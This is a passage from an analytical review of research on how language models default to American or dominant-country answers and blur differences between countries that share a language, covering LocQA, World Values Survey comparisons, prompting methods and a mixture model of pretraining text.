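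The judge found no concrete answer, local or American, in 18.2% of replies, with rates from 5% to 51% for individual models. A model that often gives no answer automatically gets a lower US bias, and US bias was closely correlated with the share of replies that had an answer (r = 0.80). When Mor-Lan and colleagues excluded the replies without an answer, the models' order changed somewhat but stayed similar (rank correlation of 0.81). Regional bias is unaffected, because these replies add nothing to any country's count.

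### Population and later training

Countries with more speakers of the language tend to have higher regional scores. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared each country's score, averaged over the models, with the number of people there who speak the language. The logarithm of that number accounted for 41% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.41), while the number itself accounted for only 14%. The score rose by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in speakers, so a country with 100 million speakers would score about 0.38 higher than one with a million.

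Mor-Lan and colleagues describe models as "demographic probability engines", a stronger claim than these numbers justify. The fit leaves 59% of the variation unexplained. Colombia has more people than Spain or Argentina, but it is not among the countries they single out as over-represented. Population also correlates with other factors that could matter more directly, such as how much text a country publishes.

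The wording of the questions may also affect which country a model assumes. Where a phrase differed between countries, translators were instructed to use the most official variant or, if several were equally official, the one from the most populous relevant country. A Spanish question that names no country may therefore still contain a faint cue to a large one. LocQA does not show how much difference this makes.

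To find out whether the biases come from pretraining or from later stages, the researchers compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They began every prompt with three worked examples that hold in any country, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so that the base models would answer in the right format. Tuning raised US bias in every model family. It also tended to reduce regional bias, so the tuned models' answers were spread more evenly over the countries that share a language. Larger models had more US bias than smaller ones, both before and after tuning.

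Both changes seem to happen because tuned models tend to list several answers, while base models usually give one. The models whose lists grew most also had the largest increases in US bias (r = 0.95). The link with lower regional bias was weaker (r = 0.47) and could be due to chance.

Part of the increase in US bias comes from the scoring, which counts a reply as including the American answer whether that answer stands alone or is fifth in a list. In Spanish, where the United States is one of the 20 locales, a complete and correct list would always include the American answer and so score close to the maximum US bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the increase a "Cultural Alignment Tax", but someone in Madrid is better off with a list that contains 112 and 911 than with 911 alone. Their stronger evidence is that the models add American answers even when the user has no obvious use for them,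 such as when someone asks in Korean for a dialling code.

Models still show some of the American default even after being told the country. When the researchers repeated the test with the locale stated before each question, models with higher overall accuracy made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were American answers (r = 0.49 across all models, and 0.64 among those with more than 70% accuracy).

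### From facts to values

LocQA contains only factual questions and none about values, as Mor-Lan and colleagues acknowledge. Its "leisure and culture" group comes closest, with questions on the retirement age, the average number of children and whether the national football team has won the World Cup. US bias in this group was low, at 0.07, while the average size of regional bias was 0.69, about three times as high as in any other group. However, three questions are too few to draw conclusions from.

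The country a model assumes for factual questions may not be the one it assumes for questions about values. Official pages that list an emergency number name the country, but people rarely label a view on obedience as Mexican or Spanish.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), an early comparison, put survey questions to five GPT models and found their answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. All the prompts were in English, so the comparison could not show whether prompting in another language would change these default values.

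Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, using three sizes of Gemma 2 and three generations of OpenAI models up to GPT-4o. They told each model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and to summarise the ten answers. The prompt did not say which country the citizens came from. A separate model labelled each summary as for or against, which gave the share in favour for each of 35 topics. They then correlated these shares with those in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

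A model counted as biased towards the United States if its answers in a language matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people speak that language natively. By this measure, all six models were biased in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. So using a language other than English sometimes moves a model away from American values and sometimes doesn't, even when the language points fairly clearly to one country, as Danish and Dutch do.

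The researchers compared the models with English-speaking countries both as a pooled group and separately, including Kenya, Nigeria, Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom. The most recent OpenAI model came closest to the United States, while the largest Gemma model came closest to Canada. The Gemma model still counts as biased towards the United States because it matched American opinion better than the pooled opinion of all English speakers. A bias in this sense does not show that the United States is the default country.

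For Portuguese, the main analysis combines Brazil and Portugal into one "local" group. Rystrøm and colleagues set out to learn which country the models resemble more and plot the two separately, but they draw no conclusion. The absence of US bias in Portuguese is compatible with the models defaulting to Brazil, to Portugal or to a blend of the two. GPT-3.5 translated the prompts from English, and written Portuguese usually has to follow either Brazilian or European conventions, so the translation may also have influenced the result by indicating one country.

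All these differences are small compared with the noise. The highest correlation between a model and any population was about 0.4. The countries' opinion profiles mostly correlate with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95, so it is hard to tell which of two countries a model with such a weak match is closer to. The models' answers were also less consistent across rewordings of the same topic than those of fresh samples of survey respondents would be. A model's consistency predicted its match with survey opinion better than its skill in the language did.

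### Language compared with a named culture

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (*Computational Linguistics*, July 2026) covers more languages and compares the effect of the prompt's language with the effect of naming a culture. In late 2024 and April 2025, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn gave ten models the same questions in 11 languages, each paired with one country. Some prompts asked only for the perspective of a human, so the language was the only hint of a culture. Other prompts, written in either the local language or English, named a culture, for example by asking for the perspective of a Brazilian person.

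For each of 23 questions from the World Values Survey, the models' answers were compared with the survey results across the 11 countries. The average correlation was 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.38 when the prompt also named the culture, and 0.44 when it named the culture in English. These correlations measure how well the models reproduced the pattern of differences across languages. Changing the language alone made the models' answers vary between countries nearly as much as naming the culture did, but the variation matched the survey less well. Differences between a model's answers in Arabic and Portuguese therefore may not reflect what Egyptians and Brazilians think.

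The next table shows how closely a model's full set of answers matched each country's average answers to the same 23 questions. Each figure is a correlation across the questions, averaged over the ten models.

| Prompt language | Perspective requested | Target country | Match with target | Match with United States | Match with Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | A human | Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
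| Arabic | An Arab person | Egypt | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| English | An Arab person | Egypt | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Portuguese | A human | Brazil | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Portuguese | A Brazilian person | Brazil | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| English | A Brazilian person | Brazil | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| English | A human | United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

When the only cue was the language, Arabic or Portuguese, the models' answers resembled American and German opinion far more than Egyptian or Brazilian opinion. Asking for an Arab perspective moved the answers closer to Egyptian opinion and further from American opinion. Asking for a Brazilian perspective had little effect, and in both languages the answers still matched American opinion much better than Brazilian opinion.

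"American" is probably too specific a name for this default. Answers to the Portuguese prompts matched Germany slightly better than the United States, and answers to the English prompts matched the two about equally. German, Dutch and American respondents answer these questions similarly, so the data can't show whether the models' answers reflect any single country's values, or which country's. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes the models' answers as fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Answers like these will resemble those of several rich countries without being copied from any of them.

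This seems to conflict with the results of Rystrøm and colleagues, who found no US bias in Portuguese. But they used different questions, included Portugal in the local group, and asked about imagined citizens, whereas Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked for one human perspective. The earlier tests of response formats showed that such differences can easily change a result.

The table also does not show a gap within Arabic or Portuguese, because Egypt is the only Arabic-speaking country in the survey comparison and Portugal is missing. The prompts asked for an "Arab" perspective, which is no more specific than the language. These studies provide good evidence that a shared language is a weak cue to local opinion on values, but much less evidence about which country a model defaults to when several share a language. They have no equivalent for values of LocQA's ranking of Spanish-speaking countries.

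### One country, a list or a question back

A model asked in Spanish for the emergency number, with no country named, could reply with one number, a list of numbers or a question about where the user is. LocQA measures which countries appear in the replies, but not which kind of reply is best. Its neutral baseline, a country drawn at random, would include Honduras as often as any other Spanish-speaking country, but almost everyone who asked would get an answer for the wrong country.

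If users are distributed across countries in proportion to population, answering for the most populous country is right for more people than answering for any other. But it is wrong for the same people every time, and they cannot tell unless the reply names the country. For a Spaniard asking for the emergency number, "In Mexico, it is 911" is more useful than "911" and only a few words longer.

A list works well when there are few distinct answers. For the emergency number, a model could list the main numbers with their countries and cover most Spanish speakers in a couple of lines. For the date of the constitution, the list would need up to 20 entries, and the model would have to choose which to include. LocQA's results suggest it would choose the large countries and add the United States.

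Asking the user avoids that choice, but models seldom do it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous questions depended on place, such as when a television series starts, which differs between the United States and Britain. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models answered more than 95% of the time, and even the most cautious asked for clarification in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. They asked even less often when relevant Wikipedia passages were added.

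The models were older, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and newer models may behave differently. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because raters tend to reward direct answers. They propose rewarding models for pointing out what a question leaves open. However, many of the same models called clear questions ambiguous, so a model that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would often ask for no reason. The behaviour also depends on the task. When Veselovsky and colleagues' questions gave no country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of those about cities and 32% of those about names.

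Users who ask about values rarely want a list of countries. A parent who asks how much weight to give to obedience wants advice and would have little use for the percentages in Mexico, Spain and Argentina. A reply can include a note that families and countries differ on this and an explanation of the assumptions behind the advice, so that the parent can at least see the default. Asking where the parent lives helps only if the model can use the answer. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's tests, naming the culture in a Portuguese prompt raised the match with Brazilian opinion only from 0.36 to 0.44.

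## How far naming the country restores the difference

When a prompt names the country, the model no longer has to assume one. If its answers for Egypt and Jordan are still too similar, either the model has learned too little about how the two countries differ, or the prompt fails to bring out what it has learned. Most tests of such prompts compare countries from all over the world, so a good result may not hold for countries that share a language.

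### Four ways to name a country

Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They compared the models' answers with those of 13 groups of respondents, each defined by a country and an interview language. Nine of the groups form three sets that share a language: Arabic (Egypt, Jordan and Morocco), English (Great Britain, Kenya and the United States) and Spanish (Argentina, Colombia and Mexico). The other four are French speakers in Canada and respondents in India, Russia and China.

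Each question came in four versions. The language-only version asked the question in the respondents' language. The user version added a sentence such as "I am from Egypt", and the persona version told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt. The third-person forecast asked how someone from Egypt would answer. The table gives the average directional alignment, which is how much closer each version came to the survey results than the plain English question did.

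| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Third-person forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made three of the four models slightly worse. The third-person forecast reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the survey by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's fell by a similar share, Qwen's by about a tenth and Claude's by 6%. A single answer can never exactly match a divided population, so some distance is unavoidable, and these figures somewhat understate the reduction in the avoidable part.

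The answers changed much more than they improved. On average, GPT-5.4's forecasts differed from its plain English answers by 0.261 but were only 0.073 closer to the survey. Claude's differed by 0.209 and were 0.019 closer. So a model can answer differently for each country without reproducing how the countries differ.

The results for "I am from Egypt" are weak partly because the user isn't asking for an Egyptian answer, and Wedgwood and colleagues leave open whether a model should give one. But a parent who mentions living in Cairo and then asks for advice is writing something much closer to this prompt than to a request for a forecast. For GPT-5.4, a user's mention of the country produced a tenth of the gain that asking for a forecast did.

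Most of the improvement came from a few topics. GPT-5.4's forecasts gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science and 0.111 on work and economic fairness. Questions about trust in institutions, corruption and democracy were much harder for all the models. On religiosity, GPT-5.4 got the order of the countries broadly right. But it forecast that Argentina and Colombia would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, and Morocco less. Respondents in Argentina and Colombia were in fact less optimistic than average, and those in Morocco slightly more.

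Naming the country worked poorly for Great Britain, Canada and the United States in every model. GPT-5.4's forecasts improved by only 0.010, 0.018 and 0.025, and Qwen's moved away from the survey (−0.020, −0.030 and −0.012). Small gains don't prove that a model lacks knowledge of these countries, because the plain English answers already resemble opinion there and leave less to correct. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that the correction needs to be more selective. But Qwen's losses mean it changed answers it should have left alone.

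### Moving towards Egypt and telling it from Jordan

In Arabic, every model came closer to the survey when forecasting. The average gain for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco was 0.121 for Gemini, 0.114 for GPT-5.4, 0.088 for Qwen and 0.036 for Claude. For three of the four models, Jordan had the largest gain of all 13 groups. But a model could improve on all three countries by giving the same generic "Arab" answer for each.

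Gains can differ between countries even when the model gives the same answer for both. In the survey, 57% of Egyptians and 88% of Jordanians named people with AIDS among the groups they would not want as neighbours. Suppose a model does not select this group when asked in English with no country named, but selects it when forecasting answers for either country. Its distance from the survey result falls from 0.57 to 0.43 for Egypt, a gain of 0.14, and from 0.88 to 0.12 for Jordan, a gain of 0.76. Selecting the group is the best single answer for both countries, so a model limited to one answer per question could not do better by distinguishing between them, and its answers can miss a difference of 31 points.

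The English-speaking countries provide somewhat better evidence. Kenya was among the groups with consistently high gains, and GPT-5.4 also gained a little for Britain. Kenyans and Britons disagree so much about religion that an answer suited to one is usually wrong for the other, so a single generic answer could hardly have improved results for both. Naming the country seems to restore some of the largest differences between English-speaking countries. Tests that ask for a number for each country could show whether it also restores the smaller differences between neighbours.

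### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues asked for such numbers in their study of everyday norms. Their 150 scenarios combined 15 kinds of behaviour, such as eating, flirting or arguing, with 10 situations. More than 25,000 people rated the scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. In the table, a compression or spread ratio of 1 would match the survey.

| Model | Compression across societies | Pattern accuracy | Spread across scenarios within a society, relative to the survey | Closest named society when the prompt names none |
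|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.58 | United States |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1.42 | United States |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.33 | Australia |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.51 | United States |

Pattern accuracy was below 0.30 in 49% to 66% of scenarios, depending on the model, so the models were often wrong about which societies were more permissive.

Pattern accuracy varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5 scored 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies disagreed about each scenario. The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about differences in how societies judge these behaviours, so the training data represent those differences better. They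 treat this as provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

In the average society, 70% of the respondents were students, so the models might have been estimating a different population from the one surveyed. To check, the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students in 54 societies and compared its estimates with the students' ratings alone. Pattern accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The students' average ratings were also nearly identical to those of the full samples, so the mismatch explains little of the error.

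The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. In Claude, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. They weren't especially close to what Americans said in the survey, which ranked between 4th and 24th of 90 by distance from the models' unnamed ratings. The default here is therefore each model's own estimate of American opinion, which differs from the opinion measured in the survey.

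### Algeria and Saudi Arabia

The study's most direct test of a shared language compares Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which used the same Arabic questionnaire. The models also received the same prompts for both countries, first in English and then in Arabic, with only the country's name changed.

For the scenarios that people in both countries had rated, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the slope of each model's estimated differences between the countries on the differences found in the survey. A slope of 1 would mean full recovery. The four models' slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so at least one model tended to reverse the differences in Arabic.

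Across all 16 societies and 30 scenarios, prompts in each society's survey language raised pattern accuracy by 0.04 to 0.12 compared with English prompts, and removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in compression. That improvement did not extend to Algeria and Saudi Arabia, the pair that shares a language. Arabic prompts add no information about which of the two countries is meant.

The samples were not nationally representative, and a typical average across the survey rested on only 54 ratings. Sampling error in the surveyed differences pulls the slope towards 0. But even if half of the variation in those differences were noise, a model that reproduced the true differences would have a slope of about 0.5, far above the highest slope observed. The Saudi survey also did not include kissing, the behaviour that GPT-5 distinguished best, so the comparison covers at most 28 of the 30 scenarios.

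One pair of countries cannot represent all Arabic-speaking countries, let alone those that share Spanish or English. Algeria and Saudi Arabia may be unusually hard for a model to distinguish, but they are far apart and have very different histories, so they are not an obvious pair for a model to confuse.

### Fourteen countries in Arabic and English

A broader comparison suggests the problem isn't limited to that pair. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. The study covered 14 Arabic-speaking countries plus Iran and Turkey. Some prompts told the model to imagine being Jordanian, for example, and others asked how an average Jordanian would respond. Both kinds came in English and in the country's own language.

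In Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Their Arabic answers for Iraq and Sudan, which are far apart, were nearly identical. The survey responses vary much more, with the countries of north-west Africa forming one group and the Gulf states another.

Some of these identical answers are correct. Nearly everyone in Egypt and Jordan calls family very important, and a model that must pick a whole number on a short scale may be right to give several countries the same one. The 46.5% in English is therefore not by itself a measure of ignorance. But the questions and countries were the same in both languages, so similar values and a short scale cannot explain why Arabic prompts produced so many more identical answers.

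Switching the prompts from English to Arabic also made the answers for the 14 countries more alike. When the prompts asked about an average citizen, the standard deviation across countries fell by a third, from 0.396 to 0.264. With persona prompts, it fell by 16%. Average accuracy fell much less. On a normalised score from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.033 points with questions about an average citizen and by 0.016 with personas. A test that reported only average accuracy would therefore have missed the loss of variation between countries.

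The effect of using Arabic differed considerably between models. Answers from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B varied 52% less between countries in Arabic than in English, compared with 23% less for ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues attribute ALLaM's smaller loss to its training in Arabic, although one model is weak evidence for that. Answers from the 32-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 3 varied 66% more in Arabic. The researchers attribute this to the base model's inconsistent handling of Arabic, so the added variation may be random rather than an improvement.

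Even when a model declines to answer, the probabilities it assigns to the answer options sometimes match the survey well.

To find out why Arabic has this effect, Zahraei and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to three versions of Llama and OLMo. These small networks are trained to break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers then used the F1 score to measure how well each feature's activity matched a label, such as "this prompt is in Arabic" or "this prompt is about Jordan". The score is 1 if the feature is active for all the prompts with the label and for no others.

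The best features for the language groups (Arabic, Persian and Turkish) had average F1 scores of 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for individual countries. One feature scored about 0.77 for Arabic and was active on nearly every prompt in Arabic script, whichever country the prompt named. No feature for a single country scored above 0.21.

The scores for countries are even weaker than they look. If 16 countries are equally common in the prompts, a feature that is active on every prompt has a precision of 1/16 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 2 × (1/16) / (1 + 1/16), or 0.12. The average country feature scored hardly better than that. An always-active feature would score higher for Arabic because many more of the prompts carry that label, so part of the contrast between language and country is due to how common the labels are.

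Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the language features explain why the countries' answers become so similar. The evidence is consistent with that but correlational. A model could also represent Jordan through a combination of features, none of which closely matches the country on its own.

### Separating the language from the country's name

Most studies change the prompt's language and the named country together, or change only one, as when they compare Arabic and English prompts that name the same country. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, varied the two separately, using requests for advice, which are closer to ordinary use than survey questions. The ten dilemmas included whether to accept an arranged marriage and whether the eldest child should move abroad. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them in English and in local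 languages, with and without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

With the country named in both cases, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's changed by 0.09 points, which could be chance. The p-values for Claude and Gemini were 0.017 and 0.034, and neither would pass the usual correction for running three tests, so it is uncertain even that the two models moved in opposite directions. Naming the country had a larger effect and made all three models' advice more collectivist. The study measured this effect less cleanly, because it ran the English version without a country only for the United States.

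Nigeria, where the study used English throughout, had the largest gap between the advice and local opinion, at 1.85 points. That figure treats a judge's score for advice and a rescaled survey answer as the same scale, which is hard to justify. The ranking is more informative, and Nigeria has a much larger gap than India (0.82), even though Nigerians use the language that models handle best.

The direction of the language effect evidently depends on the model and the task, but Arabic weakened national differences in another study. Asseri and Asseri found that their test model, JEV, reproduced 62% of the published Saudi–American difference when used in Arabic, compared with 87% in English. They varied the language of the questions and of the persona's description separately, and linked the smaller difference mainly to the language of the questions. This agrees with the conclusion of *LLMs and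 Cultural Values* that naming a culture and prompting in its language works no better than naming the culture in English.

### Better results on the value map

Not every recent test finds strong compression. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) about 40 countries, using the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. Each model gave the share of the population that would choose each option, rather than picking one, and the researchers averaged ten such replies.

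When no country was named, the models' positions on the map were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' surveyed positions. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models also kept most of the spread between countries. Each of the four models has a compression value for each of the map's two axes, and only three of these eight values were clearly below 1: 0.65 and 0.88 for Claude, and 0.77 for Qwen.

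These models are newer than those in the study of everyday norms, which may account for some of the improvement, but the tasks also differ. Each position on the map averages answers to several questions, so errors on single questions can cancel out. Researchers have also published and discussed these questions for decades, whereas few people have written about whether Algerians mind someone reading a newspaper at a party. Good results on the map therefore don't show that the models would do well on less familiar questions.

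The results from Daryani and colleagues do not show that the models can tell similar countries apart. Their 40 countries include Arabic-speaking Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Morocco and Spanish-speaking Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay, but they did not compare countries that share a language. An error of 0.15 to 0.24 units on the map is small next to the distance between Nigeria and Australia, but it could be enough to reverse the order of two countries that are close together.

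The models' picture of a country was also somewhat out of date. For the 36 countries that had moved noticeably on the map, the past survey that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference. If two countries have moved apart recently, a model that lags behind will understate the difference between them.

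### Missing knowledge, poor elicitation and poor calibration

Eriksson and colleagues say that their results cannot show why models understate differences. A model may lack information about the countries. It may have the information but not use it when prompted, which is an elicitation problem. Or it may rank the countries correctly but give them scores that are too close together, which is a calibration problem. Each problem affects the model's answers somewhat differently.

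If changing the prompt recovers the right pattern, the original prompt was eliciting the model's information poorly. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) gives a clear example from a study of two small models, 42 survey questions and 30 European countries. In the main test, Qwen 2.5 7B ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, its correlation with the survey was −0.82. A model with no information would produce a correlation near 0, so a strongly negative correlation means that the model had the right information but applied the answer scale backwards.

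On ten of those 11 questions, a higher number meant less agreement, but the prompt had given only the range of numbers. When Wang stated what the two end points meant, the general tendency to rank countries backwards on such questions disappeared. Naming the country then improved results on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison. The gap between a third-person forecast and "I am from Egypt" in Wedgwood and colleagues' results is also partly due to how the models were prompted, since the models and countries were the same.

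It is harder to show that a model lacks the knowledge, because another prompt might still bring it out. The best evidence is a pattern accuracy or slope that stays near 0 in every format. The Algerian and Saudi results look like this, but they come from only two versions of the prompt, one in each language.

Wang's study also shows that a model can rank countries fairly well with little information about each one. When Qwen's prompt gave only a respondent's sex and age, adding the country's name raised the median correlation across countries from −0.03 to 0.52. But averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours, without any language model, gave a correlation of 0.55. The average's error against each country's actual answers was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the model in the main test. Rough regional information is enough for a moderate correlation across Europe,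 but it doesn't help distinguish neighbours within the same region, such as Egypt and Jordan or Argentina and Uruguay.

If poor calibration were the only problem, multiplying every difference by a constant would solve it. Suppose a model's average across countries is right, its pattern accuracy is r and its compression is c. Its mean squared error, as a share of the variance between countries in the survey, is then

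error = 1 − 2rc + c²

With Gemini's averages from the study of everyday norms (r = 0.33 and c = 0.47), the error is 0.91, only slightly below the error of 1 from giving every society the same estimate. Stretching the model's differences between societies to their full size (c = 1) would raise the error to 1.34. Stretching them this far reduces the error only if r is greater than (1 + c) / 2, which is about 0.74 here.

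The error is smallest when compression (c) equals pattern accuracy (r). All four models in that study had a compression well above their pattern accuracy, so smaller differences between the countries would have reduced the error at the same pattern accuracy. Compression alone is therefore not evidence of a fault in how models use numbers. The models' ratings also varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely across scenarios within a society as the survey's did, which rules out a general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

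Correcting the size of the differences probably matters more where models already assign them to the right countries, as they more often do for religion. For the everyday norms, it would do little good until the models get better at matching differences to countries.

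## How pretraining text blends countries that share a language

A language model learns most of what it knows about a country during pretraining, when it is trained to predict text. If nothing in the text indicates which country it comes from, the model blends countries that share the language, and adding more text of the same kind does not separate them.

### An average weighted by text

Take three countries, A, B and C, that share a language. A produces 70% of the text in it, B 20% and C 10%. When a text takes a position on whether children should learn obedience, it is in favour 80% of the time in A, 40% in B and 20% in C. A predictor that knows only the language can do no better than

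P(answer | language) = Σ_c P(c | language) × P(answer | c)

P(c | language) is country c's share of the text. The sum is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.66. The predicted 66% is 14 points too low for country A, 26 too high for B and 46 too high for C.

The training objective leads the model to predict 66%. If the model gives a favourable position the probability p, its average loss on such sentences is −0.66 log p − 0.34 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.66. A prediction of 20% would fit C exactly but greatly increase the loss on text from A, which is seven times as common.

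The predictor's error for C is large because C supplies only a tenth of the text and because its answers differ from A's. If people in C gave the same answers as people in A, the predictor would estimate 72% and be 8 points off for both countries, even with C's share of the text unchanged. The error is therefore largest for a small country that disagrees with the large one.

Doubling all the text leaves each country's share unchanged, so the answer stays at 66%, though the estimate of the average becomes more precise. Doubling only C's text lowers the answer to 62%. If all three countries supplied equal amounts, the answer would be 47%, which is 33 points too low for A and 27 too high for C. Rebalancing the text moves the average closer to some countries and further from others, but a single number can't be right for all three.

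### Clues to the country

A regional word in the prompt changes the weights. Each country's share is multiplied by how common the word is there:

P(c | language, word) ∝ P(c | language) × P(word | c)

If the word is four times as common in C as in A and B, the weights go from 70:20:10 to 70:20:40. C's share of the weight rises from 10% to 31%, and the answer falls from 66% to about 55%, which is still 35 points too high for C. Two such words would lower the answer to 38%, and three to 26%, if they occur independently. But regional words tend to appear together, so each additional one changes the answer less. The local dishes, currencies and cities that Veselovsky and colleagues found to be very effective cues are probably much more than four times as common in their own countries as elsewhere.

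Knowing the country also improves prediction only a little. In the example, the lowest possible loss on a sentence about obedience is 0.92 bits without the country and 0.77 bits with it. Training therefore favors linking the country to the opinion, but the gain is only 0.15 bits per sentence and applies only to the few sentences that express such an opinion.

If the prompt names C, an ideal predictor drops A and B from the sum and answers 20%. A real model has to estimate C's answers from limited text, and it may fall back on what it has learned from the rest of the language. A simple way to describe this is

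estimate for c = λ × (answer in c's own text) + (1 − λ) × (answer in the language as a whole)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of relevant text from c. With λ = 0.5, the model's estimate for C is 43%. More text can help by raising λ, but only if it carries information about C. If λ were 0.5 for all three countries, the model would halve every difference between them but keep the countries in the right order. That would explain compression, but not the low pattern accuracy that Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms, so this kind of borrowing can't be the only problem.

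### Where real models depart from the average

The derivation's main assumption is that a country's text reflects its people's opinions. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt this. Censorship keeps some opinions offline, and the people who write most online content can differ from the population in age, class and gender. If 20% of people in country C favour obedience but 40% of its online writers do, even an ideal predictor given the country will predict 40%.

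Text written by people in a country also differs from text about that country. A Jordanian who complains on a forum about disobedient children has little reason to mention being Jordanian, while a foreign travel guide to Jordan names the country repeatedly. Naming Jordan in a prompt may therefore lead a model to draw more on what outsiders have written than on what Jordanians have.

Each country's share in the formula is its share of the text about the specific question. A country with a tenth of all the text could have a third of the text about obedience, or almost none. No published count of web text is that specific.

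Models also learn from many languages at once. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's tests, answers to Arabic prompts that didn't mention a culture were far closer to American and German opinion than to Egyptian opinion. An average of Arabic-speaking countries' views must fall within the range of those views, so averaging can hardly produce this result unless Arabic text represents Arab opinion very poorly. Text in other languages or the later stages of training are more likely explanations.

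A chatbot usually gives one answer rather than a percentage. If it always picks its most probable answer, a 66% prediction becomes "yes" for everyone. That answer matches the majority in A but contradicts the majority in B and C.

### Where English web text comes from

Developers rarely publish where their training text comes from, so researchers have examined public collections. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, an English collection of 365 million web pages from 2019. They located the web servers for 175,000 pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. By these figures, the sample contained about 90,000 American pages and fewer than 30 Nigerian ones.

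*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) also found that most pages in five text collections were on American servers, and most of the rest were on servers in other English-speaking countries.

A server's location is a poor guide to who wrote a page, however, because a Nigerian newspaper can rent space in an American data centre. *Wikiwhere* (2016) traced the sources that Wikipedia articles cite. The server's location alone gave the right country for 77% of references in German, but for only 30% in English and 29% in Spanish. The true American share of C4 is probably below 51%, and Nigeria's is probably well above what the server count suggests.

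Some of the text in C4 was produced by translation software rather than by an author from any particular country. The website that contributes the most text is Google's patent archive, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 come from patent offices that require a language other than English.

Opinions in C4 also vary by source, as the mixture formula implies. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was only 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model they tested had a bias in the same direction as C4 overall. This is only one comparison, but it illustrates how the mix of publishers could affect a model's associations within a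 single language.

### Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese text

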